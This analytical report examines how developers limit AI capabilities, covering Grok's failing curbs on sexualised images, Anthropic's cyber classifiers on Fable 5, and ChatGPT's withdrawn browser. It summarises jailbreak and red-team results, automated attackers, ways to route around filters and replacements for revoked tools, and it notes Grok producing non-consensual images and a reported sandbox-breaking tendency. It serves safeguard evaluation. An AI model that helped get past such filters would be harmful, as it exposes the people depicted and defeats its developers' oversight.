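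Reuters ran the retest with the clearest counts. Its article *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes how nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested Grok after the new curbs. They submitted photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented scenarios in which the person in the picture had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results of both rounds.

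| Reuters test | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successes in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Prompts like these should have been easy to catch with a filter that looks for evidence of missing consent.

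The lower rate in the second round is weak evidence of improvement. With so few prompts, a 15-point difference could be chance, and neither X nor xAI would tell Reuters whether they had changed anything between rounds. When Grok failed to produce the requested image, it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no reply, returned a generic error or drew a different person. A tester who counted every failure as a successful safeguard would therefore have included some ordinary malfunctions.

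Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them declined every time. The refusals showed that other companies' safeguards caught these requests, so the reporters had not found an unusually clever attack. They used only a photograph and a sentence or two, which is close to the least an attacker could try.

The test had two limits. The reporters never requested full nudity or explicit sex acts, and although Reuters distinguishes the Grok chatbot from the public Grok account, it does not break down its results by route or by the sex of the subject. X's promise about the account could still be true if all 98 prompts went through a route that its announcement left out, though the route makes little difference to the person in the picture.

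### Every route counts

The definition of removal in terms of C(S, B), the best score that someone with attack budget B can get out of system S, assumes that there is one system. Grok was several. Suppose a product has n routes, and S₁ to Sₙ are the systems that users meet on each of them, with their own filters, prompts and access rules. A user can choose any route, so what counts is the highest score among them:

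C(product, B) = max { C(S₁, B), …, C(Sₙ, B) }.

X pushed down the score for its public account. While a free website still produced the images, the maximum hardly moved.

Restricting the account still probably prevented a great deal of harm, because it had been posting large numbers of undressed pictures of people in public, often in reply to their own posts. X could have made the modest and fairly well-supported claim that the Grok account now rarely produced bikini pictures of women. To support the claim that Grok can't undress people, X would need to list every route by which users reach the model and test each one. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, took this approach in January for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It tested the mobile app, the website and the account on X, and rated the overall risk "unacceptable".

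Each result also needs a date, because xAI could tighten or loosen a filter at any time without telling anyone. WIRED found people on a pornography forum complaining that methods that had worked on Grok's website and app had stopped working within the last two hours, while others on the same forum were still succeeding. According to Social Media Today, months after the Reuters test, WIRED looked through hundreds of public Grok Imagine links and found dozens that led to sexualised images and videos, some made without the subject's consent.

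### What X and xAI had to prove

Offlimits, a Dutch centre for victims of online abuse, sued X and xAI in an Amsterdam court in February. xAI's lawyers argued that stringent safeguards had been in place since 20 January, and on 9 March the defendants wrote to Offlimits categorically denying that Grok could still generate the material at issue. That same day, Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real person and obtained a sexualised video, without Grok checking whether the person had consented. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that in its judgment of 26 March, the court treated this as grounds for reasonable doubt about the safeguards. The court also noted that xAI was arguing both that generating child sexual abuse material was now impossible and that nobody could guarantee this completely.

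One video was enough to refute xAI's claim because the claim was absolute, but a single video can't show how often the safeguards failed. If xAI had published a failure rate for each route and explained how it was measured, Offlimits would have needed many more attempts to dispute it. But X and xAI, as Golunova puts it, had failed to demonstrate that their measures actually worked, and the court did not leave that burden with the victims.

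The court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and X to stop offering Grok on its platform while the violations continued. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order has worldwide effect, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. A block based on the user's location can't protect someone in the Netherlands from a user in another country. The companies also had to explain in writing how they had complied, which is more than they had told the public, but confirming that the restrictions work would still take a test.

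Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It called the measures of 14 January a "welcome development" but did not close the case, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. It sent X legally binding requests for information. It then planned for its researchers to examine X, and Grok on X, in February and March using Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026).

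The audit left out the standalone service, where testers had found some of the worst failures. Ofcom (2026) said in February that Britain's Online Safety Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate standalone Grok for creating illegal images. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened a separate investigation of both X and xAI. Since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request one.

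By October, Ofcom had found that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X, and X had changed its systems in response. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By its 14 October update, Ofcom had made no finding on those duties, and it planned another update before the end of the year.

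On the day of X's announcement, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into whether xAI had broken state law. The European Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission promised to "carefully assess these changes", and on 26 January opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

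*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had published three annual risk reports under that law without assessing Grok in any of them. Vergnolle argues that every variant of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed them all. AI Forensics reads the law more narrowly and holds that Grok's own website and apps fall outside it, so harmful abilities can stay available there while X comes under pressure. The Commission's investigation could settle this disagreement, but it was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

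A new ban under the EU's AI Act took effect the day before. It prohibits AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). The ban applies to the AI system, so a standalone app is no longer exempt just because it isn't a social network.

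The ban requires providers to have "adequate technical safeguards", which can include safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). It does not require developers to remove the ability from a model's weights. The ban may also permit much of what Reuters obtained in January, since a picture of someone in a bikini doesn't necessarily show intimate parts. X's promise of 14 January was stricter on that point because it named bikinis.

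## Removal by classifier: the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has published far more about the filters on Claude Fable 5 than the little X and xAI disclosed about those on Grok. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights, to a small group of vetted organisations, beginning with members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. Anthropic runs Fable 5 with extra classifiers meant to keep the public from using it for risky work in cybersecurity and biology.

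This is the cleanest public test of removal by classifier. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so any gap between them in cybersecurity has to come from the safeguards. Anthropic claims that Fable 5 provides no "uplift" on cyber tasks over Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model already available to the public. If so, an attacker gains nothing by switching to Fable 5.

### From probe to fallback

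The filter has two stages. As the model processes a conversation, it computes internal activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text at each step. A probe, a small function trained to recognise a subject from those numbers, screens all traffic. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. When the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the response.

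If the probe flags a share r₁ of harmful conversations and the second stage blocks a share r₂ of those, the filter catches r₁ × r₂ of all harmful conversations. With r₁ at 99% and r₂ at 98%, it would catch about 97%. The second stage can correct the probe's false alarms, but it never receives the conversations the probe missed, so it makes sense to set the probe to flag too much.

What happens after a block depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice saying so. On the API, the developer gets a refusal with a category of reason, and can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer such requests automatically. In simplified form, with x as the conversation,

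Fable 5(x) = Mythos 5(x) if the filter lets x through, and Opus 4.8(x) if it does not.

Fable 5's cybersecurity capability, C(Fable 5, B), therefore lies between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Where it lies depends on how often an attacker with budget B can keep the filter from triggering, and an attacker who always succeeded would in effect have Mythos 5.

Anthropic modelled the design on its constitutional classifiers. To build these, researchers write down which content is allowed and which is forbidden (the "constitution"), have a language model generate examples of both, and train a classifier on the examples. Anthropic first used such classifiers against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In an earlier document on its safeguards, it said it worried most about a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. Anthropic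 says two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

Unlike answering a chemistry question, hacking may take an AI agent hundreds of steps of running programs and reading their output. Most of these steps look like ordinary software development. To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, and repeatedly added attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

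### The safety margin

Security professionals and criminals often use the same methods. For example, a company may pay a tester to break into its network as a thief would. The classifier usually can't tell who is asking, so Anthropic had to choose which activities to block for everyone. After Fable 5's release, Anthropic published the four categories it uses. In the table below, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program.

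| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models can't easily find | Block it until there are better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
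| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow it, apart from accidental blocks |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocks a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so they also block some that are probably harmless. This reduces the number of dangerous requests that get through. It also makes jailbreaks less useful, because one that barely gets past the boundary will usually unlock something in the margin rather than the dangerous material beyond it.

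The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier Anthropic model, because Anthropic put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner. According to the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms, and it also covers the biology filters, so it is only an upper limit on how often the cyber filter interfered with harmless work. The rate presumably varied by user and was higher for programmers than for novelists.

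### The evidence for "no uplift"

The claim needs evidence that Mythos 5 is better at cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, since otherwise there would be nothing to filter out. The most informative test is ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build an exploit. Automatic checks award up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. Each attempt can last up to 300 turns. Anthropic ran the test with all safeguards off, once without intervening and once telling the model to continue whenever it stopped early.

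| Model, safeguards off | Average milestones reached (of 16) | Share of milestones reached across three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 10.75 | 78% |
| Mythos Preview | 9.90 | 69% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.44 | 34% |

Mythos 5 reached almost twice as many milestones as Opus 4.8, and it took full control in more than half of the 41 cases without encouragement to continue. It also did better in Anthropic's tests on Firefox and other open-source software. In UK AISI's tests of early versions, the model took over a simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Fable 5 shares Mythos 5's weights, so the skill is in its weights too.

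Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench episodes (99.3%), after 27 turns on average. If Opus 4.8 took over each flagged episode completely, the average score would be about 5.56 + (3/410) × (10.75 − 5.56) = 5.60, practically the same as Opus 4.8's 5.56.

But Anthropic did not publish that score or any other cybersecurity score for Fable 5. It inferred the lack of uplift from the classifiers triggering consistently in all its cyber tests. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't account for what the stronger model accomplishes before the filter triggers. Twenty-seven turns are less than a tenth of the maximum, but they may be enough for Mythos 5 to understand the bug and pass the easier milestones. Opus 4.8 might do better continuing from there than starting from the beginning. Running Fable 5 through ExploitBench with its fallback switched on would settle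 the question.

The prompts in the 407 ExploitBench episodes also ask openly for an exploit, so the result measures how well the filter recognises an attacker who isn't hiding anything. This is the lowest attack budget, and the claim has to hold at higher ones.

Even if it does, the claim falls short of removal, because Opus 4.8 can't serve as the reference model. It reached more than a third of the milestones. Anthropic claims

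C(Fable 5, B) ≤ C(Opus 4.8, B) + ε,

which caps the advantage over a product already on the market. The cap also depends on the filter staying in place. In its assessment of biological risks, Anthropic concedes that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unfiltered abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. A thief would get the cyber abilities in the same file.

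### Attacks on the filter before launch

In the weeks around the launch, Anthropic and outside testers tried to get cyberattacks past the filter. They used realistic tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware or a worm, and compromising a target machine. Anthropic made the tasks easy enough for models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to complete most of the time, so a failure would probably mean that the safeguards had stopped the attack, not that the model lacked the skill. Because the tasks were this easy, a success shows that the filter let something through, but not that the attacker got more help than Opus 4.8 offers.

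A jailbreak can be task-specific, working for one cyber task, or universal, working for most or all of them. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to stop every jailbreak.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions; later, some attacks of several steps |
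| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

UK AISI got furthest against the launch version. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After roughly two more days, they had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model used tools, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get it to finish a long attack. UK AISI called these interim results from a compressed testing period. It warned against using the time they took to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because its staff had to adapt their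 methods to long tasks as they went.

UK AISI, the most successful tester, was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. The filter had therefore only partly met Anthropic's expectation. It had prevented reliable use of the model for complete attacks, but not for individual answers. As of 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

The bounties, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, are less reassuring than they look. Participants in the public contest made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. That averages 36 seconds per attempt, so many must have been slight variations or quick tries. Two attempts succeeded, both on simpler tasks that also had more legitimate uses. The target in the public contest was Opus 4.8, protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar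 but separate probe, because each model needs a probe trained on its own activations. Only participants in the private contest attacked Fable 5 itself, and strict identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of submissions. Anthropic later continued the private contest as hourly-paid work, partly because the contest was so hard that participants might have lost interest.

In both contests, participants could not connect their own software to the model through the API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Real attackers can do both. A later experiment by Anthropic on its biological weapons classifiers suggests how much this may matter. The company had an automated system attempt eight questions from its bug bounties against each of three generations of classifiers. The system did better than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied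 in the other. It took one or two days for each, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The experiment covered biology, not hacking, but a bounty in which participants find little is clearly weak evidence about what an automated attacker would find.

Anthropic had tested the cyber filter with its own automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The attacker could talk to the target model for up to 400 turns and backtrack whenever it was blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 with its ordinary safeguards, 57% against Opus 4.8, and 5% against Fable 5. Fable 5 is the most capable of the three models, so its safeguards must be responsible for the drop. This is Anthropic's best evidence that the filter works against an attacker who adapts. Anthropic considers the remaining 5% unimportant because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses.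 A stronger attacking model might raise the figure.

### What the outside firms found

Anthropic also hired several companies to attack the safeguards. Most of them tested Opus 4.8 running with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs found a way around the safeguards on exploiting a Firefox vulnerability, one of the tasks Anthropic most wanted to block. Its testers had developed the approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. They also got past the safeguards on several simpler tasks, but none of their methods worked on other tasks. They spent about five more days using a published attack technique and did not produce a universal jailbreak.

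10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. Its testers noticed that the classifiers responded both to risky words and to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared. ALICE, another testing company, also failed to complete any of the tasks, though it found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tested the final launch version with single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, whether the partner sent them plainly or with one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. UK AISI had got the same version to answer single questions within hours, but it used a new attack that it had developed. The partner used a fixed list of attacks that Anthropic's engineers could also have found and trained against.

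Anthropic published all these results, and it also wrote the tasks and paid some of the testers. But it printed UK AISI's unfavourable findings in the institute's own words and listed the weaknesses of its own bounties. At the end of July, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published independent evidence in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. The comparison shows that strong filters are possible and that some large companies had not built them.

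### The Amazon report

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Europa Press article *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had bypassed the filters in less than two days and extracted instructions for cyberattacks and chemical processes. At the end of the month, Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks reported so far to be minor.

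Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, which led Anthropic to suspend both models until 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous. The company tested less capable models on the same vulnerabilities, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify them. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin, where the filter blocks routine defensive work as a precaution.

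The reply is consistent with what Anthropic had promised, which was that Fable 5 would help no more with security work than Opus 4.8, not that it would refuse all such work. If Opus 4.8 finds the same bugs, the report doesn't contradict that promise. But even if those results were harmless, the technique might produce worse ones on other tasks. To find out, a tester would have to apply it to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot, such as the harder cases in ExploitBench. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but the evidence it describes is the comparison on Amazon's examples.

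Anthropic changed the filter anyway, working with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it expects the answers to lack the detail an attacker would need. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies to one technique that the engineers knew about when they trained the classifier, so it can't be used to predict how well the filter will stop a new one.

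The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which to a user can look much like a weaker model. The programmer who blogs as paddo recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that after the model's return many people believed Anthropic had made it less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

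### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about whether Amazon's finding mattered, and no common standard existed for deciding. Anthropic therefore began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
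- Breadth counts how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation reflects how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability depends on how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance if no fix is expected soon, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Going by Anthropic's account of it, the Amazon report would probably be rated CJS-0.

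Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because every scanner now detects the bug.

This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes severity a poor measure of whether a filter works. As rival models improve, the same hole in Fable 5's filter becomes less severe without anyone repairing it. Discoverability creates a similar problem. A technique that a trusted tester has kept confidential scores zero on that criterion because criminals don't have it. If UK AISI found a universal jailbreak and told only Anthropic, the severity score would be lower than if a criminal had found it,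 even though the filter would have failed just as badly.

Severity scoring also means that Anthropic's September statement about jailbreaks rules out less than its June one. In June, the company reported that nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it reported no evidence of a *critical* jailbreak for Fable 5 or its successor. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to use, on a model that offers attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to find might not qualify.

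### Fable 5.1

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which again share the same weights. The new model is better at building exploits: on ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 reached 12.61 milestones on average when told to continue, up from 10.75 for Mythos 5, and took full control in 222 of 410 runs. Fable 5.1 still falls back to Opus 4.8, so the gap between the filtered model and its fallback grew from about 5 milestones to about 7, and a user who bypasses the filter now gains more capability than before.

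Anthropic also changed what the filters block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, because defenders usually have access to it. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin because the model is more skilled, but it reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did. Both block more than Claude Opus 5, which was released between them.

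The filters also appear to lower performance on harmless work. Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side, and paddo points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. The two models have the same weights, so the filter must cause the gap, apart from any random variation between runs. The gap is a more useful measure than the share of sessions with a block, because it shows how much harmless ability the public loses along with the dangerous kind.

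Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest score possible on Anthropic's own set of harmful cyber requests. Anthropic also added seven tasks to its automated attacker test, dropped two old ones, and reran it with eight runs per model. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Because the tasks changed, this result can't be compared with the 5% from June.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and judged one to be permitted defensive work. Six of the other ten led to no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got a working exploit, but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

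Those four sessions bear directly on the claim of no uplift. Fable 5.1 provided uplift only if the weaker model could not have done the job without it. In that case, the combination gave the testers something that neither the filter nor the weaker model was supposed to allow. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results unaided, but it presents this as an expectation, not a tested result. An easy check would be to give the weaker model alone the same tasks and the same amount of human help.

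Other testers got less from the model, and 10a Labs obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon from over 6,700 prompts. Gray Swan used its own automated attacker on 24 pieces of vulnerable code. It got Fable 5.1 to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes demonstrate them, both of which the new policy allows, but not to write a working exploit. Gray Swan also asked 200 questions in conversation and got useful answers to two, neither among the 100 that were clearly harmful.

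UK AISI, which had made the most progress against Fable 5, was left out of testing before the release, a first for an Anthropic model according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The September results look better than the June results, but they come from Anthropic and companies working with it, so part of the improvement may be due to who was testing. In June, a government team using its own methods got past the filters on single questions within hours, and nobody has published a comparable attempt on Fable 5.1.

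The public can also use the weights through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest patches. Any customer with an enterprise subscription can buy it without the vetting required for direct access to Mythos. The product does only certain kinds of work, which limits what an attacker could do with it. But as with Grok's separate apps, tests of one route don't cover the other, and the red-teaming results cover only Fable 5.1.

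### Fewer blocks, and a pause

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they too share one underlying model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in early testing, the new filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than those on Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

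Both things can be true if the classifiers have become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. The drop in blocks can't show this by itself, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers missed more attacks. To tell which explanation is right, a tester would need to run both versions on the same harmless requests and against the same adaptive attacker, and report the results together.

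Blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, while the stronger model has kept improving. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in an Anthropic test, and a Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in scans of Firefox's code. The less restricted models are catching up in some respects. Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3% of the same set of vulnerabilities. For this kind of work, the gap between what Anthropic holds back and what it sells more freely may depend more on the filters on Opus than on those on Fable.

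If a filter keeps missing the same share of attacks, those attacks do more harm as the model behind it gets stronger, so filters need to improve as models do. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

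## Removing tools and access: ChatGPT's browser and the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's pause on new releases kept models from people who had never used them. Developers can also withdraw something people already have, such as one of the model's tools or access to the model itself. Both changes can take effect within hours, and neither alters the model's weights.

### The browser that OpenAI switched off

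In 2023, OpenAI gave subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of its chatbot, a test feature called Browse with Bing, which let the model look things up on the web. Users discovered that when they asked ChatGPT for the text of a paywalled article, it sometimes printed it. OpenAI switched the feature off on 3 July. In a statement quoted in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall access flaw*, OpenAI admitted that Browse could "occasionally display content in ways we don't want".

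A narrower fix was possible. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* reports that the head of Microsoft's Bing had said Bing Chat already had a mechanism to keep paywalled text out of its answers if the publisher had flagged the page. A similar filter would have missed unflagged pages but left the rest of browsing working. OpenAI instead removed the whole tool and restored it in September.

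Unlike a filter or an instruction, switching off the tool left ChatGPT with no program to fetch a paywalled article, however cleverly a user phrased the request. But subscribers also lost all their harmless browsing. Windows Central's *ChatGPT pauses Bing integration to stop people from bypassing paywalls* notes that ChatGPT had to fall back on what GPT-4 had learned from training data that ended in September 2021. People who wanted current answers could still use Bing Chat. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* notes that Bing Chat had been the better choice for such questions before ChatGPT had a browser.

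### What a model keeps when it loses a tool

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a web page by itself. The developer describes each available tool in text placed before the conversation. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format, such as a search for certain words. A separate program carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The probability of a reply y then depends on the system prompt s, the conversation x and the tools' results r, and is written p(y | s, x, r; θ).

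When a developer revokes a tool, r is empty. The model can no longer act or get new information through that tool. But the weights, θ, are the same, so the model keeps the knowledge it acquired in training and its skill in using the tool, including how to phrase a search and which results to trust.

Tests that developers run with and without tools show how much a model's performance depends on those tools. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. Anthropic ran it on Mythos 5 both without tools and with tools for searching the web, fetching web pages, and writing and running code. The June system card also gives scores for other models.

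| Model | Without tools | With tools | Points lost without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

Without tools, Mythos 5 lost less than a tenth of its score and still did slightly better than Opus 4.8 did with them. Offering an older model would therefore limit performance on questions like these more than disconnecting the newer one from the web would. The figures for Gemini and GPT-5.5 come from their developers, who may have run the test differently.

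Among the three Claude models, the stronger ones lost less without tools. The same happened on CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts in scientific papers, where Opus 4.8 lost 9.4 points, Mythos Preview lost 6.3 and Mythos 5 lost 4.6. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and tools have less room to help when a model already scores close to 90%. But the results suggest that taking tools away removes less capability as models learn more in training.

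That applies only to questions whose answers a model could have learned or worked out. A model can't learn from training what a website published this morning, and it can't send an email without a connection to a mail program. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the open web. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on it with search and code tools, and Anthropic gives no score without them because the test measures how well a model searches. Losing a browser can therefore lower a model's score by a few points or take away nearly all of it, depending on the task. The exam results also don't show how much the browser alone contributed, because Anthropic removed the code tools at the same time.

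### Substitutes for a missing tool

Some tools can replace many others. A command line lets a model run any program on a computer, and if the computer is online, one short command will download a web page. If a developer removes the browser but leaves a connected command line, browsing becomes less convenient but is still possible. Current models are good at command-line work, and Mythos 5 scored 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. To stop such a model from browsing, the developer would also have to block the computer's internet connection.

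Even without a specialised tool, a capable model may find another way to do the job. ProgramBench gives a model a compiled program and its documentation, and asks it to write new source code that behaves the same way. The model has no internet access and no decompiler, the usual tool for turning a compiled program back into readable code. The programs Mythos 5 wrote still passed between 84% and 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many working sessions it had. Anthropic did not run the test with a decompiler, so we can't tell how much one would have raised these scores. But withholding it would not have stopped Mythos 5 from reconstructing software.

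API customers can supply the missing tool themselves. They describe a search function in their prompt, write the program that runs the searches, and send the results back to the model. The model has learned to use whatever tools the text describes, so it can work with the replacement much as it would with the original. The developer can't switch off the replacement because it runs on the customer's computer. Even without the API, someone using an ordinary chat app can look up a page and paste in the text.

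Revoking a tool therefore lowers C(S, B), the best score within a given attack budget, mainly for people who can't or won't build a substitute. If the budget allows a few hours of programming, someone can build one and regain most of the lost score without retraining the model.

### Checking permissions

A model's answers can mislead a tester about which tools it has. A model with a browser may answer from memory or wrongly say it has no internet access, while one without a browser may answer a question about the news correctly because it guessed well or the user's wording gave the answer away. To find out what the system can reach, a tester should also inspect its permissions: the tools it has, the passwords and keys those tools hold, and the network connections the computer allows.

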